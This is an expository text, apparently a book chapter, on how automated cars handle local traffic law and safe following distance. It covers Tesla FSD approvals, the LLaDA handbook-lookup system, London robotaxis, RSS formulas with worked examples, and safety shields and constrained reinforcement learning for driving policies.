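In late February 2025, China's industry ministry began to require approval for over-the-air software updates related to autonomous driving. Tesla had planned a free trial of FSD from 17 March to 16 April, but Chinese users reported that the trial had stopped, and the company said it would release the feature once the approval was complete, according to Reuters' *Tesla says will release FSD feature in China after software approval* (2025). The rules cover changes to a car's "major technical parameters" and require companies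 to report accidents, according to KrASIA.

Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that a year after the release, owners were still sharing tickets for straddling lanes, running red lights and entering bicycle lanes. Others praised the system for driving like a human. These anecdotes can't be used to estimate a violation rate, because drivers who have been fined repeatedly are more likely to post about their experience.

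FSD's legal status in China remained unclear throughout 2026. In May, Tesla listed China among the markets where FSD was available, but on the same day unnamed sources told China Daily that the complete version had no official approval (Ma, 2026, *Tesla's full-blown FSD version not available in China*). *Tesla's Supervised FSD Undergoing Limited Gray-Scale Testing in China* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) describes a restricted test release on about 5,000 cars. In August, Tesla's list of 12 markets where customers could subscribe to FSD omitted China, while its American website still called FSD available there (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China*). In December, Musk hoped for Chinese approval before the end of the year (Matta, *Tesla FSD*).

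### Looking up the local rules

A driver who learns to obey rules by imitation has to see many examples of local driving before the habit changes. Li and colleagues, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tried a more direct approach in 2024, which was to give a language model the local driver's handbook. Their system, LLaDA, needs no training. Suppose that a driver from California is in New York City, plans to turn right at a red light and hears cross traffic honking. LLaDA then works as follows:

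1. It receives the planned manoeuvre ("turn right"), a description of the scene and a description of the unexpected event ("someone honks at me"), all in ordinary language. A person can write these descriptions, or a model that turns camera images into text can produce them.
2. GPT-4, the language model, reads this information and picks one or two keywords, each no longer than two words.
3. A search finds the paragraphs of the New York handbook that contain the keywords. Li and colleagues don't give GPT-4 the whole handbook because irrelevant text can make its answers worse.
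4. GPT-4 reads the plan, the situation and these paragraphs, and writes a new plan. Here, it tells the driver not to turn right on red in New York City unless a sign permits it.
5. In an automated car, a motion planner turns the new plan into a path.

LLaDA only needs a different handbook to work in another city, whereas the temporal-logic methods described earlier would need new formulas for every rule that differs. But LLaDA produces advice in words, so it doesn't measure the margin by which the car keeps a rule, and it provides no formula for checking the final path. Its keyword search can also miss a relevant paragraph, such as an exception listed elsewhere in the handbook under another term.

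One published example shows how hard it is to judge LLaDA's output. A driver from California is on a German motorway when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, and LLaDA's output is to "move to the right" and let it pass. Li and colleagues count this as a success, yet they also explain that pulling over to the right is the American rule and not standard in Germany. When motorway traffic slows to walking pace or stops, German law requires drivers to leave a gap between the leftmost lane and the lane beside it. The advice is therefore wrong for a driver in the leftmost lane, who has to move left.

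Li and colleagues also asked 24 people to rate LLaDA's instructions in eight situations. The raters judged the instructions very or extremely helpful in 82.8% of answers, more than the 70.3% in which they said the instructions strictly followed local law. The paper calls these percentages of participants, but 70.3% matches 135 of the 192 answers and doesn't match any whole number of the 24 people. The raters were mostly American and the questionnaire supplied the relevant law, so they could judge whether an instruction matched the excerpt, but not whether LLaDA had found the right part of the handbook.

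A further test checked whether LLaDA gave dangerous advice at stop signs, at red lights, in heavy rain and when a pedestrian crosses the street. LLaDA made no errors in 50 examples of each, but with that few examples the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The right behaviour in these situations is also much the same everywhere, so the test provides little evidence about how well LLaDA adapts to local law.

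For automated driving, Li and colleagues combined LLaDA with GPT-Driver, a motion planner based on a language model. They trained the planner on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested it on recordings from Boston, where it keeps right.

| Measure | GPT-Driver alone | With LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path | 0.63 m | 0.62 m |
| Distance from that path after three seconds | 1.04 m | 1.02 m |
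| Average collision rate | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| Collision rate after three seconds | 1.07% | 1.04% |

The improvement is one or two centimetres in distance and a few hundredths of a percentage point in collisions, and the paper gives no margins of error. Neither measure counts broken rules. Over three seconds, most cars continue along their lane, as they would under almost any traffic code, so a real gain in compliance could have little effect on these averages. A collision is counted when the planned path overlaps the recorded position of another vehicle, which could not react to the plan.

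Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 was too slow to run inside a car's control loop and that LLaDA needs accurate descriptions of the scene. Newer models may have eased both problems, but LLaDA still depends on the description. If it had been running in Chen's car in Beijing and had received a description with the bicycle lane mislabeled as a right-turn lane, it would have looked up the rules for right-turn lanes.

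LLaDA also does not detect when it is needed. A human driver has to notice that something is unusual and ask, and Li and colleagues leave an automatic detector to later work. In the New York example, the honking alerts the driver, but someone who enters a bus lane at the wrong hour may not realise anything is wrong until a ticket arrives.

### Robotaxis in London

Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxi service in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). It began with 15 electric Fords, each with a safety driver who takes over if necessary. Wayve's system learns from experience and uses neither detailed local maps nor fixed rules for responding to other road users, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, which summarises a report in the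 magazine Autocar. In principle, this makes it easier to bring the system to a new city, because engineers don't have to map every street and write rules for it first. However, engineers also have no obvious place to add a new rule, so learning from local driving becomes more important.

The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) lists the city's medieval layout and "jaywalking pedestrians" as difficulties. Jaywalking is an offence in many American cities, but in Britain people may cross most roads wherever they like. A policy trained to predict pedestrians mainly at crossings would therefore match neither British law nor British custom.

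A passenger reported that one of the taxis stopped in Whitehall behind a car parked in the middle of the road, apparently treating it as the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer around it. The rules were not in doubt, since it is correct to wait behind a queue and to pass a parked car. The error was in the local judgement needed to tell them apart, which depends on clues that no traffic code lists, such as brake lights or an empty driver's seat.

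The safety drivers are also there for legal reasons. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, and that this licence requires a human driver. Britain had opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but the service did not use it.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has been testing cars in London and plans to offer public rides there in 2027, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. In its home state of California, the motor vehicle department banned Waymo's cars from motorways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone. The company had already recalled 3,900 cars in June because a software problem could lead them into closed zones. Waymo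 cars had earlier driven past signs announcing that a ramp was closed.

At a construction zone, as at a border, the rules about where a car may drive change within a few metres, and old maps and habits become misleading. Waymo's cars had years of experience on American roads, so these incidents suggest that familiarity with a country's permanent rules is not enough. A company entering London has to handle both British rules and the temporary signs that override them.

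### What regulators require

In June 2026, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle standards adopted its first rules for automated driving systems. They apply to Levels 3 to 5, where the system does the driving under at least some conditions. Manufacturers have to demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules" in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and to monitor performance after the cars go on sale, UN News (2026) reports. China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States have endorsed the rules, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Endorsement does not always make them binding. Canada, for example, still has to adopt them through its own regulations, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones.

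The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but it doesn't give regulators a number. The German motorway recordings suggest that the average driver may not be careful enough to serve as the standard, so someone still has to decide how far above average a careful driver is. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as driving "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. This also leaves a question open, because the Act specifies the harm signal for the safety constraint and requires a limit on it, but leaves the limit's value to be settled elsewhere.

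Bennett Jones also notes that a system may not rely on self-modifying, real-time learning. This rules out a car that uses reinforcement learning to learn foreign traffic rules by trial and error on public roads. Manufacturers would have to do the learning beforehand, in simulators, on test tracks or from recordings, and then install a fixed policy. In China, they may also need approval for the update. China will have a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems from July 2027, according to a headline from Internet Info Agency.

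A car's approval for a country's roads can be unrelated to how well it follows local traffic rules, as a Korean case shows. South Korea's safety standards require drivers to intervene directly when the car changes lanes. American-made Teslas may still use Full Self-Driving (FSD) there because a trade agreement makes Korea accept compliance with American safety rules. Chinese-made Teslas, about 77% of those in the country, need special approval. *Korean authority rejects request for full self-driving for China-made Teslas* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the authorities rejected Tesla's application for lack of safety evidence. The application was five pages long, and three of those were cover sheets from a Dutch approval. Both groups of cars use the same roads under the same traffic law, so the difference in treatment does not reflect how well FSD follows Korean rules.

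The Netherlands approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026. The EU lets a member state provisionally approve technology that does not fit existing regulations, and other states may then recognise the approval. Italy became the twelfth country to allow the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026). Italian drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for safety. EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population. Germany, France and Spain had not approved the system by late November.

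To support its application, Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests at traffic lights, crossings, roundabouts and similar places in six European cities, with an overall pass rate above 99%. At roundabouts, the pass rate was 98.9% across 6,974 tests, or about 77 failures. Tesla says none of the tests involved a safety-critical event. The tests took place on fixed routes, which makes the results easier to compare but less informative about streets where Tesla's engineers had not driven before.

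Tesla also asked for permission to let the car exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic is faster. Custom and written law conflict here, and the company proposes to follow custom. To support the request, it examined 708 randomly chosen moments in Europe when the system was above the detected limit. In 98% of what it calls the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it.

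This shows that the system follows the flow of traffic, but not that the flow is safe. Following it can be justified, since a much slower car can also cause danger, but that depends on the road. The comparison would look just as good on a street where everybody speeds past a school. According to a Reuters report quoted in Jalopnik's *Finland Allows Tesla FSD, So Long As It's Not Called That* (2026), Finland granted provisional approval only after Tesla tightened the speed settings, which critics had said encouraged speeding. Matta reports that in December the European Commission was still asking for changes to the system because of safety concerns.

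## Safe distance when the road and other drivers are uncertain

Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not specify that distance in metres. The distance depends on the grip of the road, the state of the tyres and brakes, the weight of the load and how hard the driver ahead brakes. A car can measure its own speed and the gap ahead, but it has to estimate these other factors. The safe set, meaning the gaps that prevent a collision, is therefore unknown, even though the harm signal (a collision) and the limit (none) are known.

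Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that finding safe gaps by driving and counting crashes would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once every million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

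The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, instead proposed formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The formulas express five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but it can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop others from driving into it.

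### The formula for following distance

RSS bases the safe gap on a bad but plausible case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind may speed up during its reaction time, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead until it stops. The starting gap must be at least the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers.

The calculation needs both speeds, vᵣ for the rear car and v_f for the front car, and four assumptions:

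- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is its greatest acceleration during that time.
- b is the least braking it applies afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking of the front car.

During the reaction time, the rear car covers vᵣρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of vᵣ + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2b. The minimum gap is therefore:

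d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The following car has a reaction time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of at least 4 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vᵣρ | Travel at the original speed before the car reacts | 20 m |
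| ½aρ² | Extra travel from speeding up | 1 m |
| (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b | Braking from 22 m/s to a stop | 60.5 m |
| −v_f²/2B | Travel of the car ahead while it stops | −25 m |
| d | Minimum gap | 56.5 m |

Comparing the two stopping points is enough, because the cars can't collide earlier and end up apart. The front car brakes harder, so once it is slower than the rear car it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

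The formula also needs a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too short. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during the reaction time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This avoids a collision and ends in a safe gap or a standstill, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the proof with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion. The proof covers movement along the lane and assumes that cars move as the model describes. It does not establish that a real car can brake at 4 m/s² in the conditions it meets on the road.

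### Which assumption matters most

If both cars braked equally hard and the rear car did not accelerate, the gap would be 20 metres, the distance the rear car travels during its reaction time. Allowing for the rear car's acceleration adds 11.5 metres, nearly all of it because it then starts braking from a higher speed. The other 25 metres come from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car.

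| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| No acceleration during the reaction time | 45.0 m |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 12 m/s² | 64.8 m |
| Own braking falls to 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| Own braking falls to 3 m/s² and the other car's to 6 m/s² | 68.3 m |
| Reaction time of two seconds | 91.0 m |

If the car's own braking is weaker by 1 m/s², the required gap grows by about 20 metres. On a wet road the car ahead also takes longer to stop, which reduces the required gap by about eight metres. But this reduction may not apply if the car's braking is weak because of its own worn tyres.

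Suppose the software uses an assumed braking rate of 4 m/s² and leaves a gap of 56.5 metres, but the tyres allow only 3 m/s². If the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and everything else matches the example, the car hits the stopped vehicle at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h.

The difference in braking also explains why formulas for the same legal duty can require different distances. At 108 km/h with a one-second reaction time, Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway formula requires about 32 metres because it assumes the two cars brake almost equally hard. RSS with the example's values requires about 103 metres.

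Reaction time matters even more if part of the software runs outside the car. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to such services. In the example, a network delay of a tenth of a second would add more than three metres to the gap.

### Choosing the numbers

The rear car cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake, so it has to assume a maximum, B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of B as a trade-off. A high value covers more real situations but makes the car more defensive, and an infinite value would mean treating every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set these values, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

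Intel published a software library for RSS before any regulator had set values for it, so it had to choose provisional ones. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* takes its braking values of 4 and 8 m/s² from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, but notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². It suggests a reaction time of one second for the automated car and two seconds for all other vehicles, since the car may be unable to tell which ones have human drivers. With Intel's values, including acceleration of 3.5 m/s², the formula requires about 41 metres at 50 km/h. German drivers commonly use half the speed in km/h as the distance in metres, which gives 25 metres.

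Much of the difference comes from the assumption that a car may accelerate while it is reacting. Intel found that at 50 km/h with a two-second reaction time, assuming acceleration of about 4 m/s² increases the gap from 40 to 80 metres. Intel suggests assuming that cars accelerate only up to the speed limit. It decided against a smaller gap for cars that do not intend to accelerate, partly because a slope can speed them up anyway.

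Intel based its assumed sideways acceleration on the width of a lane. A two-metre car in the middle of a three-metre lane has half a metre on each side. If Intel had assumed strong sideways acceleration, driving next to another car would count as unsafe, so it chose 0.2 m/s², which keeps the movement within half a metre. This value lets traffic flow, but cars can swerve far harder, so it is safe only if drivers in the next lane stay within it.

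Keeping a longer gap also reduces the number of cars a road can carry. If cars are five metres long and travel at 20 m/s, a gap of 56.5 metres allows about 1,170 cars per lane per hour, and a gap of 76.7 metres allows about 880. The German rule of thumb gives a gap of 36 metres and about 1,760 cars. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a longer gap, and the automated car then has to drop back again.

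### What is reasonably foreseeable

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that developers have to consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of someone who could jump into the road at any moment. A driver who always expected this could hardly pass a pedestrian, so drivers rely on experience of what people usually do.

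According to IEEE (2024), a companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find values for the assumptions in a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds and check the chosen values against the safety model's output. IEEE's working group warns that following the document does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Recorded traffic can supply the values needed to calculate a safe distance. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the method in IEEE 2846 to derive limits on other road users' movements. Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project to choose values for several safety measures, including RSS, from existing American recordings. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of nearby vehicles, treats motorways and cities separately. It estimates acceleration and braking from data because both vary with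 the road surface, weather, vehicle and driving style.

*A Driving Risk Surrogate and Its Application in Car-Following Scenario at Expressway* (2022) fits a different measure of risk to Chinese driving habits. It uses data on 3,063 pairs of cars, one following the other, recorded in less than 20 minutes on an urban highway in Nanjing. The fit depends on natural driving being generally safe, which the German motorway recordings call into doubt for following distance.

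Ordinary recordings also contain few emergencies, so they can underestimate B. If engineers set B to the hardest braking in a recording, say 5 m/s², the gap in the example shrinks to 41.5 metres, which is 15 metres too short if a frightened driver brakes at 8 m/s². More data would show how rare such braking is, but someone would still have to decide how rare it must be before a car may ignore it.

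### Estimating grip, load and hidden people while driving

Fixed values have to suit bad conditions, so they are too cautious on most days. A car could keep a shorter gap if it estimated its own braking ability as it drove.

Load is the easier quantity to estimate. Suppose a lorry's brakes can apply a force of 60,000 newtons. At 15 tonnes the lorry slows at 4 m/s², but at 20 tonnes it slows at only 3 m/s². The software can calculate the lorry's mass during any gentle acceleration by dividing the engine's force by the acceleration it produces.

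Grip is harder to estimate, because gentle braking feels much the same on dry and wet roads. The difference shows clearly only when the tyres are close to slipping, so testing the limit directly means approaching it. A cautious system would assume poor grip at first and shorten the gap as it gathers evidence of better grip. Even a good estimate applies only to the road the car has already covered, and conditions ahead may be worse, such as ice on a bridge.

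A car cannot measure its distance to a person hidden behind a parked van, so the software has to assume where someone might appear and choose a speed that leaves room to stop. If a pedestrian could step out 15 metres ahead, a car with a one-second reaction time and braking of 4 m/s² has to drive at no more than about 28 km/h. With braking of 3 m/s², the maximum is 25 km/h. Making this assumption at every parked van would make city traffic very slow, so developers again have to decide what is reasonably foreseeable.

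*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, a method for robots, trains a policy and a model of the robot's movement in simulation. It predicts the physical conditions the robot is in and adjusts the model with a small amount of real-world data. A safety filter checks the policy's actions during use.

### Adaptive shielding

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of estimation with a shield, a run-time check that replaces unsafe actions. In the paper's simulations, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction change between episodes, and the learner never observes their values.

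The method starts with a neural network that learns from a million recorded simulation steps. The network produces a set of functions g₁ to gₖ, each describing one pattern of how the robot's state can change after an action. In a new episode, the predicted next state is a weighted sum of these patterns:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

Here, s is the current state and a is the action. The software picks the weights b₁ to bₖ that best fit the movements observed so far in the episode. If the robot keeps sliding further than predicted, the weights shift towards patterns with more sliding. The policy also takes the weights as input, so it can adapt without further training. The weights capture the combined effect of the hidden parameters, but they don't provide separate values for friction or braking that an engineer could use in the RSS formula.

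At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the shield draws several possible actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It scores each action by the predicted safety margin minus 2Γ, where Γ is an allowance for prediction error. The factor of two covers errors in the positions of both the robot and the obstacle.
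4. It picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score anyway.

Suppose an action would leave the robot 0.3 metres further from an obstacle than the minimum distance. With an allowance of 0.1 metres, the score is 0.1 and the shield permits the action. On a surface where predictions are less accurate and the allowance is 0.2 metres, the score is −0.1.

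The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. If the bound may fail 2% of the time and there are 100 past errors, the method sets the bound at the 99th smallest error. An adaptive version adjusts the bound as new errors arrive.

During training, the policy also receives a penalty for favouring actions that lead to harm in the long run. Kwon and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero for every policy that causes no harm, so it does not change which of those policies is best.

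### What the shield guarantees

The main theorem bounds the long-run share of steps that are unsafe:

share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

δ is the rate at which prediction errors may exceed the allowance, which the experiments set at 2%. ε is a number between zero and one that accounts for situations in which the shield finds no safe action. If it always finds one, at most 2% of steps are unsafe. If ε is 5%, the bound is 6.9%, and if ε is one, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring ε is zero would require complete knowledge of how the environment behaves.

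The theorem also assumes that the allowance fails no more often than intended. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only if the order of the data doesn't matter, but a moving robot's position always depends on its last one. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and use the adaptive version, with data from the current episode only, to keep the failure rate near its target. The hidden parameters also have to stay constant during an episode, but a car can drive from dry asphalt onto ice.

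For the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield collects errors and applies no allowance. A car that makes ten decisions per second would therefore drive for ten seconds, or 200 metres at 20 m/s, without an allowance when it knows least about the road's grip. At ten decisions per second, the 2% bound would allow one unsafe step every five seconds on average. An unsafe step means coming too close to an obstacle, which is less serious than a crash, but the bound is still far looser than the one fatality per billion hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want.

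### Results in simulation

Kwon and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Two robots, Point and Car, had to reach a target, press a button, push an object or follow a circle while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. The researchers trained each method three times, then tested it with more obstacles and with hidden parameters outside the training range.

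Combining the shield and the training penalty produced fewer violations during training than the comparison methods did, with competitive rewards. It also balanced safety and reward well in the harder tests. Two older approaches, CPO and Sauté, also kept violations low in those tests but collected less reward. The competing methods received the true values of the hidden parameters, which gave them an advantage. However, each method was trained only three times, and the results of several competing methods varied widely.

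The shield's full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute than with the underlying learning method alone.

The Car robot has little in common with a road vehicle because it drives in an open area without lanes, traffic law, or a driver ahead who might brake suddenly. The hidden parameters describe the physics of the simulation, so a good estimate of them would help a real car with its own braking but not with B, the braking of the car ahead.

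The shield also predicts only one or two steps ahead, because errors build up over longer predictions. In the RSS example, the rear car needs 6.5 seconds to stop, or 65 steps at ten decisions per second. A shield that checks only two of these steps could allow an action after which braking can no longer prevent a crash. RSS avoids this problem by calculating all the way to a standstill.

Kwon and colleagues have not yet tested their method on a physical robot. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on a TurtleBot 2. Their method becomes more cautious where its model of the robot is inaccurate, and the robot learned with little human intervention. But a TurtleBot 2 is a small indoor robot that moves at less than one metre per second. If both braked at 4 m/s², it would stop within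 about 12 centimetres, while a car travelling at 20 m/s would need 50 metres.

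## Keeping a learned driving policy within its limits

Engineers who have a formula for the safe gap, or a way to count broken traffic rules, still have to keep a learned policy within that limit. The two approaches to this both take the limit as given. One penalises harm during training until the policy learns to avoid it, and the other checks each action on the road before the car carries it out.

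### Penalising harm during training

The usual training method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by subtracting excess harm from the reward:

score = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

R(π) and C(π) are the policy's expected total reward and harm, d is the limit and λ is the penalty weight. The algorithm improves the policy for the current weight, measures the harm C that results, and then adjusts the weight:

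λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

The step size α determines how fast the weight changes. The "max" stops it from becoming negative, because a negative weight would reward harm.

Suppose the harm signal counts the seconds a car spends too close to other vehicles, and the limit is 10 seconds per trip. Overtaking a slow lorry adds 5 to the reward but raises the harm from 6 to 14 seconds. The weight starts at 0.5 and α is 0.05.

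1. The eight extra seconds cost 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is less than the reward of 5, so the policy overtakes. The harm is four seconds over the limit, and the weight rises to 0.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.7.
2. The extra seconds now cost 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the policy stays behind the lorry. The harm is four seconds under the limit, and the weight falls back to 0.7 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.5.

The cycle then repeats. The average harm is exactly 10 seconds, but every other trip breaks the limit. Müller and colleagues criticise this oscillation. A smaller α reduces the swings, but the weight then takes longer to rise while the policy is still dangerous.

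The weight also changes only after harm has happened. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, counted collisions during training on a long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway. A standard Lagrangian method had about 450 collisions in 2,000 episodes, against about 560 for the same algorithm without a constraint. They point out that collisions become rarer as the policy improves, which leaves the algorithm with less to learn from.

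Using one weight on the safety constraint for the whole trip treats an empty road and a crowded junction alike. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, first published in 2023, that trains a neural network to produce a separate weight for each situation. The ideal weight is zero where the car is safe, positive at the edge of safety, and infinite where no policy can meet the constraint. The harm signal combines the gap to another vehicle with the speed at which the gap is changing. It registers harm when a safe situation becomes unsafe or an unsafe one fails to improve, so the policy gets feedback long before a crash.

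### Checking each action on the road

Engineers can use a shield with the finished policy and also during training. If the policy chooses among a few manoeuvres, the shield can remove the unsafe ones (masking). For continuous quantities such as acceleration, it can replace the proposed value with the nearest safe one (projection). For example, if the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² but the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or harder to stay safe, the shield makes the car brake at exactly 2 m/s².

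One way to work out the nearest safe value is a control barrier function, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. The function h measures the safety margin, such as the actual gap minus the required gap. At each step, the shield requires:

next h ≥ (1 − κ) × current h

κ is a number between zero and one. With κ = 0.2 and a margin of 10 metres, the next margin has to be at least 8 metres, the one after that at least 6.4 metres, and so on. The car may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly, and it never crosses it. Acceleration changes a car's speed first and the gap only afterwards, so driving needs a more complex version that also considers how fast the margin is changing.

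All these methods need a model that predicts an action's consequences. It has to cover the car's own movement and usually that of other road users, so an error about grip or another driver's braking carries over into the shield. A shield can also be too strict. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed barrier makes cars brake too early and yield too often at junctions without signals, because it intervenes just as strongly when the policy is reliable as when it isn't. Their barrier becomes stricter when several neural networks disagree about an action's worst outcomes or when those outcomes vary widely. They report that it balanced safety and efficiency better than existing methods in simulation.

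A harder problem arises when no action passes the check. For example, a car may have one vehicle too close in front, another too close behind and a third beside it. Kwon and colleagues' shield picks the action with the best score even if that score is negative. Other methods handle the situation differently:

- Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, allow only "Idle", which keeps the current speed. They count this as safe by construction, but if the vehicle in front brakes, keeping the same speed can cause a crash.
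- Fischer and colleagues pass the learned path to a conventional planner that may break the collision constraint in return for a penalty. The planner therefore always finds a path, but that path may be unsafe.
- Hu and colleagues add random noise to an action that their model rates as too risky. The new action may be safer, but nothing guarantees it.

Researchers were already restricting the actions of learned driving policies in the 2010s. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura used predictions of other cars' movements to exclude dangerous actions while a policy learned to handle junctions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues calculated before training which actions would satisfy a temporal-logic rule with a required probability. Their policy could choose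 only among those actions, and it was more efficient than a hand-written rule in a simulated junction. The guarantee applies only if real traffic behaves like the model used in the calculation.

### Dividing a total limit among single actions

A limit on expected total harm does not restrict how the harm is spread over a trip. If the limit is 10 units for a trip of 100 steps, a policy can meet it by causing 0.1 units at every step, or by driving perfectly for 99 steps and causing all 10 units in the last one. If each unit is a minor lapse, the first policy is slightly careless throughout, but 10 units in a single step may mean a serious accident.

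Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, addresses this with a shield that converts the total limit into a limit for each step:

limit for this step = (harm budget left ÷ steps left) × g

The factor g is at most one, and it falls when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If an action's estimated harm is above the step's limit, the shield replaces it with a fallback action. With a budget of 10 units and 100 steps to go, the limit is 0.1 units when g is one, and 0.05 units in dense traffic where g is one half.

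If a safe fallback always exists and the harm estimates are correct, every action stays within its step's limit and the total harm stays within the budget on every trip. A constraint on expected harm limits only the average across trips.

Tomashevskiy writes that the shield becomes stricter as harm builds up, but this happens only if an action exceeds its limit. For example, if the first step causes 5 units of harm, the limit for the next one falls to 5 ÷ 99, or about 0.05. If every action keeps to its limit, the remaining budget never shrinks proportionally faster than the remaining time, so the limit (before multiplying by g) stays the same or rises. After 50 steps without harm, it is 0.2 units, and after 99, the last action may use the entire 10 units. The formula therefore doesn't rule out the careful driver who has one serious accident. Engineers could add a fixed maximum for every step,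 but they would have to choose it themselves because the total budget doesn't determine it.

The experiments used highway-env, a simple driving simulator, with four tasks and four levels of change in the traffic. Tomashevskiy ran the same learned policy with and without the shield. These are the average collision rates:

| Task | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% |
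| Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Junction | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Curved track | 8.6% | 0.3% |

The average fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. The improvement was smallest in merging under the most changeable traffic, where the rate fell from 2.5% to 2.0%. The harm signal was closeness to other vehicles, or to the edge of the road on the curved track, because collisions are too rare in short simulations to guide the shield.

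The paper compares its shield only with a policy that has no shield. A shield with a fixed limit might have prevented just as many collisions, so the experiments don't show that dividing up the budget helps. The paper doesn't state the size of the budget. It reports no speeds or rewards, although a shield can prevent most collisions by making the car drive very slowly. A theorem limits the loss of reward, but it assumes that replacing an action affects the reward only at that step, whereas a car prevented from changing lanes can remain stuck behind a lorry for minutes.

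The shield cut the measure of dangerous closeness by more than 90% in most of the 16 conditions, but the smallest distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries shrank in 15 of them, which is puzzling. Tomashevskiy thinks this shows that the shield intervenes selectively and doesn't force the car to keep large gaps. This is possible, but in one merging condition the smallest distance falls from 12.3 to 0.12, which would be almost a collision if the figure is correct.

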